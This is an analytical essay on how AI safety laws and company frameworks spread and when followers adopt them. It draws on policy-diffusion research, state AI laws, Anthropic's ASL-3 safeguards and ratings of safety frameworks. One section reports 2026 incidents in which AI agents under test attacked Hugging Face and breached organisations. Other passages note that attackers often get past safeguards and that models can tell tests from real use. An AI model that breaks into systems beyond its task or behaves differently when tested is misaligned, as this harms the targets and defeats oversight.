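Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of an EU rule spreading because the companies under it had promoted it abroad, although the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft had called for an American version of the GDPR after it took effect. In the one clear case, European companies subject to an environmental auditing scheme joined green groups in supporting a similar international standard, which was adopted in 1996.

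In their account of direct copying, a government learns if it adopts similar rules after they have proved successful, and imitates if it adopts them before there are data on their success. They credit this distinction to Shipan and Volden, who based it on whether a government looks at the policy or at the government that adopted it, not on timing.

The two versions differ on how to classify a country that studies a new EU law closely and copies it within months because the EU usually drafts its laws well. Judged by date, this is imitation, although the country may have no wish to resemble the EU. What matters for the timing of AI laws is that the country relied on the EU's reputation for good drafting and didn't need to see the law in operation. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that China had often copied EU rules quickly, on subjects from toy safety to mergers.

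A proposed law can influence other governments before it passes. In 2022, before the EU had passed its AI law, a Brazilian legislator described the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for changes to a Brazilian AI bill. Similar laws don't prove influence, so Siegmann and Anderljung suggest tracing how an idea moved from one government to another, as well as checking who acted first.

They tentatively forecast that both routes would operate for parts of the AI Act, and that copying would be more likely in China than in the US federal government.

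### The race to the top, and the pull the other way

Companies can also adopt safety rules that no government requires. Supporters of voluntary frameworks hope for a "race to the top", in which one developer's higher standard puts pressure on the others to match it. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) traces one earlier version of the phrase to research on car emissions. California set stricter limits than other states, and car makers met them to keep their Californian sales. Later studies found similar upward pressure on labour rights and on standards for how companies operate.

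Customers could put such pressure on an AI developer. A bank or hospital choosing between two similar models may prefer the one whose maker has published a safety plan. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to have a similar effect, since buyers elsewhere might take compliance as a sign of a trustworthy product and think badly of a company that kept lower standards outside the EU.

Hiring could work the same way. Researchers who worry about severe risks can choose between employers, so a company without a framework gives its competitors an advantage in recruiting them. This motive is hard to check from outside, because companies rarely publish why candidates turn them down. Customers and candidates can see at once whether a framework exists but may never find out how well it works, so a company under this kind of pressure would want to publish one early.

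Companies may also adopt a framework to influence the law. They can offer it to legislators as a model, or as a sign that no law is needed. The tobacco industry made a deliberate effort to influence the law when cities began to pass stricter smoking rules, campaigning for state laws that would preempt them. An AI developer's framework can only help in such an effort if it exists before the legislature votes, so a bill's timetable could determine when the company publishes it.

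The pressure not to adopt safety rules can be as strong as the pressure to adopt them. A developer that spends months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that releases one in the meantime. The European Commission estimated that the draft AI Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing high-risk systems, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 per cent. A company that accepted costs like these voluntarily would be at a disadvantage unless its rivals did the same.

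Shipan and Volden found that cities feared losing customers to neighbours without a smoking rule, but they found no evidence that cities delayed their own rules to attract customers from neighbours that already had one.

An invented example shows how the two pressures combine. Two developers are each deciding whether to adopt a framework. A developer that adopts loses 2 units to testing and delays, and another 3 in business if its rival doesn't adopt. A developer that refuses while its rival adopts loses 4, because customers and recruits trust it less. Each developer therefore adopts if its rival has a framework, losing 2 instead of 4, and refuses if its rival has none, losing nothing instead of 5.

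The outcome is stable if both developers adopt or if neither does. One developer's adoption gives the other a reason to hurry, whereas in the earlier example of two states considering an AI law, one state's trial gave the other a reason to wait. An industry like this could go years without frameworks and then adopt them within a few months, even though nobody had learned anything new about whether they work.

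One developer still has to adopt first. Suppose it values having a framework at 3 for its own sake. It is worse off by 2 if it adopts alone, but better off by 1 if the rival follows, so it should go first if it expects the rival to follow soon. This is the reasoning behind the race to the top. It depends heavily on how much trust a holdout would lose. If that loss were 1 instead of 4, the rival would not follow, and the first developer would remain worse off by 2.

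A law that binds both a developer and its competitor removes the disadvantage of adopting safety rules alone. A developer that already has a framework may therefore support a law requiring every developer to have one, even if it would have preferred no rules.

### Policies that spread without succeeding

Gilardi and Wasserfallen argue that research on policy diffusion has moved away from the view that governments evaluate each other's policies and the successful ones spread. They call this view technocratic and give several reasons to doubt it.

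Politicians care whether a policy is popular as well as whether it works. The Swiss canton of Ticino led other cantons in banning the burqa, although almost the only people who wore one there were rich tourists. The ban won 65.4 per cent of the vote in a referendum, and politicians in other cantons soon proposed their own. They were responding to a political result, which they knew as soon as the votes were counted.

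Ideology affects what governments learn from each other's experience. Policymakers tend to look to governments run by their own party and to discount evidence for policies they already dislike. Early adoptions also change the debate elsewhere by making an idea seem less extreme. In *The politics of policy diffusion* (2019), Gilardi and Wasserfallen argue that a narrow focus on adoption dates leaves out much of this politics.

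Fear of competition can spread a policy even when the competition is imaginary. Since the 1980s, almost all Swiss cantons have cut or abolished their inheritance taxes, and the reformers' main argument was that wealthy residents would otherwise move to lower-tax cantons. But two economists found no link between these taxes and where wealthy older people chose to live. A state legislature could similarly delay an AI law because it fears that developers would leave, whether or not any of them would.

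Governments can also adopt a policy in name only. Ghana adopted an inflation target in 2009, as many richer countries had, but set it at 7 to 9 per cent, and prices rose by more than 19 per cent that year. The AI frameworks without capability thresholds may also have been adopted in name only. A developer that mainly wants to be seen to have a framework has little reason to wait for evidence of how well the leader's stronger one works.

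Gilardi and Wasserfallen expect imitation to be more common late in a policy's spread, because each adoption makes the policy seem more appropriate, but Shipan and Volden found that imitation faded within a couple of years. Both can be right if a small city copies a particular leader soon or not at all, while the pressure to conform keeps growing as more places adopt the policy. A company that publishes a framework three years after the leader may be doing so because nearly all its competitors have one, so its lateness is not evidence that it was waiting for results.

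### When followers should adopt

If followers copy, compete or are compelled, adoptions should cluster soon after a leader's move, a summit deadline or the start of a legal duty, before anyone could have evaluated the leader's regime. News that the regime had gone badly should make little difference to followers unless it also weakened the pressure on them.

Copying, competition and compulsion should each produce a somewhat different pattern of adoption. Governments that copy a leader should do so within a year or two, and those with small staffs should be quickest. If competition drives adoption, direct rivals should go long periods without adopting rules, and then several should adopt them close together. A pledge with a deadline should lead to adoptions just before the deadline, mainly by signatories.

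Legal deadlines can greatly speed up adoption. When North Carolina preempted local smoking rules, it gave local governments three months to pass rules that would remain valid. They passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before, according to a study that Shipan and Volden cite. The deadline is enough to explain the rush, without any new evidence about smoking rules, because governments that waited would lose their chance to act. An expected federal law could prompt a similar rush of state AI laws if it spared those already in force.

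When followers adopt rules close together in time or place, the clustering alone cannot show whether they copied, competed or were compelled. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, treats such clusters as consistent with diffusion, but not as tests of why it happened.

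Adoption dates will be most informative where a deadline and a result are far apart. If a summit deadline fell a month after an encouraging report on a leader's framework, either could explain a burst of new frameworks. Comparing companies that had signed the summit pledge with those that had not would then help, because both groups could read the report but only the signatories had promised to meet the deadline.

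## The case that politics and events at home set the date

A government may adopt an AI law in a particular year for reasons of its own, rather than to copy, compete with or obey a leader. One party may have just won full control of the state, the governor may be about to leave office, or an AI system may have broken into a company's computers. The government could still borrow a leader's wording, but the leader would have little influence on the date.

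### Party control

The best evidence for this view comes from state laws on other subjects. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 policies that US states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on matters from abortion to bicycle helmets. Of these, 549 come from a database that political scientists built and 53 from economics papers on the effects of state laws.

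They then used a hazard model, which analyses adoption year by year as Shipan and Volden did for smoking rules, to find which states' earlier adoptions best predicted a state's own. For each state, they identified the geographically closest one-third of other states, the one-third most similar in population and economy, and the one-third most similar in presidential voting. They also identified the states with the same party control, meaning the same party held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

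A score from −1 to +1 measures how concentrated earlier adoptions were among the similar states. Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy, and a state without it has 15 states in its nearest third. If five of the 16 adopters are among those 15, about what chance would produce, the score is 0.01. If ten are, the score is 0.998.

The table gives the weight of each kind of similarity in predicting adoption. The last row applies to states under one-party control.

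| Similarity | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party in control of the state | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

A weight of 0.64 means the odds of adoption rise by about 90 per cent as the score goes from 0 to 1. The weight of 0.12 for the 1970s means a rise of about 13 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. DellaVigna and Kim conclude that nearby states were the best predictor of adoption until 2000, though the 1980s don't fit this well, and that party has been the best predictor since. States with divided governments showed no tendency to follow one another.

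Voters might explain this pattern, since states that elect the same party may want the same laws. DellaVigna and Kim checked by adding survey measures of voters' opinions, along with migration between states, for the 33 states with enough survey data. The weight on presidential voting after 2000 fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the weight on party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. They take this as a sign that parties are pushing policies from the top down. Their clearest example is Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When states could expand it from 2014, the federal government paid the full cost for newly eligible people at first and 90 per cent later. Republican states still held back, although a larger share of their residents would have gained. When Medicaid began in the 1960s, how a state voted had not predicted when it would join.

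DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of an imaginary policy that California introduced in 2000. With the weights of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West and to some similar states elsewhere, such as Florida. With the weights of the 2010s, it spread to the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. The frontier AI laws look more like the second simulation. New York and Illinois, which followed California, are far from it and had Democratic governors and legislatures.

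This evidence doesn't show that a leader is unimportant, because a Democratic legislature might follow California closely out of trust in other Democrats' experience. To isolate the effect of party control, DellaVigna and Kim studied 118 switches from divided to one-party state government between 1990 and 2020. They compared each state's chance of adopting policies that leaned towards the new governing party with its chance of adopting policies that leaned the other way. The gap widened by about 2 percentage points in the four years after the switch, starting in the first year. The typical chance of adopting any one policy in a given year was about 5 per cent. The chance of adopting policies that leaned neither way did not change, and 141 earlier switches, from 1950 to 1989, had no such effect.

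This is stronger evidence than the hazard model because other states' experience does not suddenly change when a state holds an election. The new government could see nearly the same results as the old one, yet it acted sooner on its own party's policies. But the comparison covers only policies that at least five states had already adopted, so it doesn't show what prompts the second or third state to act, which is the stage frontier AI laws have reached.

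### Policies that worked and policies that didn't

If followers wait for success, a policy that works should win over some governments that would otherwise oppose it. Party should then matter less to the adoption of successful policies than of failures. DellaVigna and Kim were able to examine this for some of the policies in the economics papers. They divided these policies into those with good effects and those with harmful, mixed or no effects.

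From 2000 to 2020, party control had about as much weight for the 19 effective policies (0.59) as for the 18 ineffective ones (0.62). Before 2000, its weight was indistinguishable from zero for both groups.

That counts against the waiting explanation but doesn't refute it. DellaVigna and Kim did not test whether effective policies spread faster or reached more states, and they had no measure of effectiveness for most of the 602 policies. Many of the policies had also already spread by the time the papers came out, between 2012 and 2021, so legislators could not have read the findings before they voted. Volden's study of children's health insurance is a better test of learning in this respect, because it used a measure of success that states could see at the time.

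They also found that policies now spread faster. Of the policies introduced from the 1950s to the 1970s, 57 per cent had reached no more than ten states after ten years, compared with 33 per cent of those introduced since 2000. Followers that move this quickly have less time to learn from a leader, though news of results may travel faster too.

### State AI laws up to 2022

AI laws have a much shorter record. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, starts with 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. The bills covered topics such as facial recognition, discrimination by insurers' algorithms and partnerships to attract AI businesses. The researchers estimated each state's chance of passing its first AI law in a given year, then repeated the analysis with more than one law allowed per state.

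The economy had the clearest association with adoption. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65 per cent lower odds of adoption in the first version and 61 per cent lower odds in the second. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators did not want to seem indifferent to jobs when work was scarce. Higher inflation was also associated with fewer AI laws, but the researchers used the national rate, which was the same for every state in a given year. It therefore can't explain why one state acted before another, and the handful of years studied is too few to show much about why some years had more laws.

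Full Democratic control went with odds about nine times as high in the first version and six times as high in the second. These effects are large, but the estimates are so imprecise that they pass only the loosest of the usual statistical tests. Party control made no clear difference to whether legislators introduced AI bills. In final votes on consumer protection bills, Democrats were almost certain to vote yes, while a Republican's estimated chance of doing so was 84 per cent. Votes on other AI bills showed no clear party pattern.

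Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect from earlier adoption by a bordering state or an ideologically similar one. This seems to support the view that leaders matter little, but the data were too thin to rule out a strong influence from neighbours. In the first version, the 95 per cent range for a bordering state's effect runs from odds about 60 per cent lower to odds about 15 times as high.

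Parinandi was cautious about this in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast interview. He thought that consumer groups and technology companies were behind the early bills and that states were not yet copying one another's laws. He called his data "already dated" and expected more copying in the years ahead. The Illinois law, which builds on bills from California and New York, suggests that he was right, at least about how legislators write their bills.

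### The incidents of 2026

An accident or attack can put a law on the agenda everywhere at once. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's investigation found that about 700 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

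The White House chose a voluntary accord instead. President Donald Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the companies promised audits and board oversight. They also agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Internal teams are to fix any problems they find, and the board committees are to enforce the repairs.

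The incidents probably influenced the date of the accord and some of its content, since its promise to stop models from entering other systems describes what had gone wrong that summer. But the administration's politics explains why it was not a bill, since the administration already preferred voluntary measures before the attack. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On the day of the accord, the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

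The incidents most clearly brought action forward in California. Governor Gavin Newsom convened a panel of four experts after AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. On 18 November he released recommendations that included letting the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. That week, the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. In his September order setting up the panel, Newsom also told state agencies to speed up two laws he had just signed, on independent verification of AI systems and a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The incidents may also have won votes for those two laws, but since the bills reached him by September, they were probably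 well advanced by July.

Other steps only look like responses. KFBK News Radio's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) appeared on 7 July, four days before the attack began, so the Illinois law cannot have been a reaction to it. Baker Botts connects the wave of breaches to tougher enforcement, including an investigation of AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so anyone going by the announcement dates alone would probably have got the order wrong.

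By late November, the incidents had led to proposals in Congress but no law. Several proposals, including bills for independent audits and for testing before release, had support from both parties, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's review of the new requirements. The attack had not quickly led to frontier laws in more states either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report from late October, covered the same three states that had acted before the attack.

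Trump announced a federal task force on AI on 4 October, with a report due within 120 days, or about the start of February 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the task force's members and the accord's signatories met on 3 December and agreed on some dates. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a first board review by the January date. All six companies therefore signed before any of them could see how the accord worked for another.

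### The political calendar in California

California's next steps show how much a date can depend on who is in office. Newsom, whose term ends in January, said on 23 November that he wanted legislators to pass the new safety bills within 30 days, before he left (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature was not due back until 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act quickly once he took office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Both men had the same recommendations and evidence, but they had different dates in mind because of their terms. CalMatters adds that many people expect Newsom to run for president, which would give him another reason to want the bills passed under his name.

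The number of seats a party holds can also determine when a law takes effect. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode urging support for the plan, Wiblin explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. A two-thirds vote in both chambers could make it binding on the day the governor signs it. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats, so if they stayed united, they could bring the date forward by months without Republican votes. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would still take effect about three months after the session ended.

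Wiblin also mentions that about three quarters of Californians wanted mandatory safety testing before the incidents. That support alone had not produced the stronger rules. The attack, the election and the end of Newsom's term made the rules urgent for people who could act on them.

### Whether an incident is a result

A defender of the waiting explanation could cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. By then, California's law had been in effect for six months and OpenAI had published a safety framework. The attack could therefore count as a result, because rules that let companies set their own standards had not prevented serious harm. California's panel seems to have drawn that lesson, since it recommended that the state set minimum standards itself and that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

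One of the panel's proposals also fits what people had learned from working under the existing arrangements. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that they would be hired again. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. California was learning from what happened under its own rules, as governments do in the isolated version of Volden, Ting and Carpenter's model, so this doesn't show that followers were waiting for California.

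For a follower, the attack was mainly news about the danger. A government that had never heard of California's law would have received the same news at the same time and might have started work on its own law. The attack also could not show that a shutdown power would help, so a state that adopts one in response is relying on an argument about what might have stopped the agents rather than evidence that the power has worked elsewhere.

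The White House and California also drew very different conclusions from the same events. Trump favoured what he called "self-policing", while Newsom wanted state standards and emergency powers. Each response was close to what that politician already preferred. They agreed on outside auditors, and both may have learned that from the attack, but Illinois had put annual outside audits into law before the attack.

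The objection would be more convincing if a follower had identified the provision that failed in the leader's law and written its own differently for that reason. Committee hearings and drafts of the bill could show this. Without such evidence, a shared reaction to an incident explains a law passed soon afterward at least as well as learning from the leader does.

### Dates that would look the same without a leader

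If domestic politics determines when states adopt AI safety laws, adoption should follow changes in who governs. States should be more likely to adopt them in the first year or two after Democrats win full control, regardless of what has been reported by then about California's law. States with divided governments should mostly not adopt them, even after an encouraging report. If Parinandi and colleagues are right about the economy, a rise in unemployment should also slow adoption.

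If politics and events at home set the date, laws should cluster at the end of legislative sessions and shortly before governors leave office. After a serious incident, governments with little connection to each other should act within months, and their rules should differ along party lines. Repeal of California's law, or proof that it had worked, should have little effect on how quickly other states act unless it also changed their politics.

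Early 2027 will be a poor time to test any of this. In January, Becerra takes office and New York's law takes effect, and the first board reviews under the White House accord are due by the end of the month. If another state passes an AI law that spring, it could be responding to an election, the incidents of 2026 or news from any of these regimes. A state where Democrats gain full control in a year without a major incident or new report would be much more informative, as would one where an important report appears and the same politicians remain in power.

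Nobody can observe when followers would have adopted their rules if California had never passed its law. The wording of a follower's law and its timing can have different causes. A legislature may take most of a bill's text from California and still pass it in the year the legislature's majority party wins the governorship. Shared wording is therefore good evidence that a leader influenced the content of a follower's law, but poor evidence that it influenced the timing.

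## Whether AI safety regimes yield results that a follower can read in time

In the earlier example of two states considering an AI law, waiting was worthwhile only if the follower had a better than two-thirds chance of being able to read the leader's result. The chance may be far lower under real regimes. Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that to copy good policies and avoid bad ones, US states need experiments they can observe, time to learn from them, and policymakers with the incentive and expertise to do so. Without these, states may copy, compete or obey instead of learning, and a bad policy can spread as easily as a good one.

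Two policies from the first months of COVID-19 show how time affects whether states can see a policy's results before adopting it. By 2 April 2020, about two weeks after the first statewide stay-at-home order, 38 states had followed. Most experts expected the orders to work, but nobody had time to check. Mask mandates spread more slowly. Only a few states tried them in April, and researchers later estimated that mandates in 15 states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases by the middle of May. The governor of Texas, who had refused to issue a mandate, partly reversed himself in the summer, and by August most states had one.

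Shipan and Volden treat mask mandates as a case of learning, though they also mention that infections were surging and that leading Republicans had begun to endorse masks. Even so, the conditions for learning were unusually good because states counted cases, only some had mandates, and a mandate could show an effect within weeks. AI safety regimes are much harder to learn from, although some kinds of results are easier to get than others.

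### What Anthropic's safeguards showed

The most detailed evidence on whether a regime is workable comes from Anthropic, which runs one. Its policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of that level. These safeguards are meant to keep people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to keep sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its weights.

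Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company activated these protections without having established that the model was capable enough to need them. It couldn't rule out that the model was, and it wanted to refine the safeguards before they became essential. It had started preparing them when its newest model at the time still didn't require them.

The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. According to Anthropic's later account of the safeguards, more powerful classifiers then look for attacks that got through. A bounty programme rewards outsiders who find a way past the classifiers. When the company discovers a new attack, it can generate similar ones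 and train a new classifier on them. The classifiers are meant to stop someone extracting a long chain of help with a weapon, not to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

Anthropic protects its model weights with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. The limit works because the files are large. If a model's weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed (both figures are invented), a thief who had already broken in would need 100 days to get them out.

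Nine months after the release, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that the company had met it "at reasonable costs". A rival could learn from this that a leading developer can filter its model's answers and stay in business, and it could copy many of the measures. But it could not tell how much they cost, because Anthropic gave no total and had said only that its classifiers needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also wanted other developers to adopt similar policies, which gave it a reason to describe the costs as reasonable.

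The standard had also become slightly less demanding. On 14 May 2025, days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard excluded sophisticated insiders, not only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company called the revision minor, but the standard described as "feasible" is the revised one.

The finding is also less useful to followers that release their models' weights. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, update to the *International AI Safety Report*). A developer that gives its weights away has no use for controls against their theft, and users who run the model themselves can leave out its classifiers. That developer can learn little from Anthropic's experience about what an equally protective regime would cost.

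Success at ASL-3 also does not show that the next levels would be workable. Anthropic thought that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. It quoted a RAND report that described protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". This concern was one reason it replaced some of its commitments in the new version of the policy.

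### Why a quiet year says so little

Evidence that a regime has reduced harm is much harder to get, because a prevented catastrophe looks the same as one that was never going to happen. An invented example shows how slowly a follower would learn. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent in any year, and a regime that works would cut it to 2.5 per cent. A legislator starts out thinking the regime is as likely to work as to do nothing.

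Suppose a follower starts out 50 per cent confident that a leader's safety regime works, meaning that it halves a 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe. After two years without a catastrophe, the follower should be only 51.3 per cent confident, and reaching 90 per cent would take about 85 such years. If the yearly risk without the regime were 50 per cent, six years would be enough. A single catastrophe would be stronger evidence than a long quiet spell. Even at the lower risk, it would cut the follower's confidence from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.

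Followers might do better to count smaller incidents, which are more common. But a law that requires developers to report incidents will probably increase the number of known incidents, so a rise could mean that the reporting works. It is also hard to compare the number of incidents before and after the law if nobody counted them before.

Followers can also look at how well safeguards stand up to attack. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers using specially written inputs get past models' safeguards less often than before, but still succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. Testers can produce such a figure soon after a model's release. It measures how strong the safeguard is, but the harm prevented also depends on how many people would have tried to cause serious harm and how much the model would have helped them.

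### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected its own tests to provide the missing evidence. Under its original plan, if a model reached an important threshold, such as being able to help produce a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add safeguards and then use what it had learned to persuade other developers and governments to act.

In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had mostly come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models now passed most of the company's quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

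Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a large wet-lab trial, which involves practical work in a laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

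Precaution makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a company protects every model that might be dangerous, nobody finds out which of them would have done harm without protection. That is better than finding out through actual harm, but a follower who sees no attacks can't tell whether the safeguards prevented them or were unnecessary.

Anthropic was more positive about the rest of its record. The policy had pushed its staff to build stronger safeguards, since they couldn't launch a model without them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version in 2023, long before they could learn from any ASL-3 release. Governments had begun to require frameworks by law. These results show the policy's influence, which doesn't establish that it made anyone safer.

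### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The wet-lab trial had a timing problem that affects every evaluation of an AI safety regime. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, contrast AI models, which improve significantly from month to month, with major laws, which usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

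They also report, as a rough measure of the pace, that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Task length had at least tripled in that year. If it kept tripling every year, it would have more than doubled in the nine months between the first ASL-3 release and Anthropic's assessment. It would grow about sixteenfold in the 30 months or so between the signing of the Illinois law and the first official report due under it.

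New abilities in models can matter more than improvements in existing ones. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, its models were essentially chatbots. By the time it assessed the policy, they could browse the web, run code, use computers and take a series of actions on their own. A follower reading the assessment in 2026 therefore learned partly how the policy had suited an earlier kind of product.

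Some results stay useful longer than others. How long lawyers need to prepare a framework, for example, probably doesn't depend much on the model it covers. Evidence that a safeguard failed also stays useful longer than evidence that it worked. There is little reason to trust a filter with a stronger model if it failed to contain a weaker one, but a filter that worked may still fail on the next model. Good test results have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability before release.

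### What the scores of frameworks measure

Outside researchers have tried to judge the frameworks without waiting to see whether harm occurs. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The paper scores 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

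The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has thought of. Analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. On each criterion, a framework gets 0 per cent if the company doesn't mention it, 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

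| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
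| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion. That score is three times the median, and the high marks are spread across different companies. Naver, near the bottom overall, scored 90 per cent for stating how often it would test its models. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for its risk committee, while nine of the others scored zero on that criterion. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

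Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to a measure counts against claims that the measure is impractical. If so, the frameworks themselves would be evidence for followers. The argument holds only if the company keeps its commitment, which the scores don't measure because the researchers assessed documents and not conduct. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although its framework had promised to share such results.

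The ranking also depends on who does the rating. Meta ranks just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another project, AI Lab Watch, considered more than the frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored the version of Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 rewrite.

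A bigger problem for the idea that followers wait for a leader's results is that a framework could earn the same score on the day it is published as after two years in use. A follower can use the scores to find out which framework is most complete without waiting, but they won't show whether any of the frameworks works.

Revisions to a framework could be more informative, since a company that drops a rule after trying it may have learned something. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the company found them useless or just inconvenient. The Illinois duty to publish reasons for important changes may eventually help.

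Bengio and colleagues similarly consider the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, since most are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard outside audits. They also cite research that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. The two assessments are not entirely independent, because Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on both.

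### Judging a law in its first year

The first evaluations of California's Senate Bill 53 appeared before anyone could observe its effects. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for lacking a systematic way to check companies' compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers' tips and the state Attorney General's suspicions. A month later, Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees the law protects. The two criticisms are more serious together because the law relies on whistleblowers for much of its information.

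The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) appeared ten days later. It compares the law's text with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement. All three evaluations could help a legislator who is drafting a similar bill, but none is a result of the law, because none needed it to be in force.

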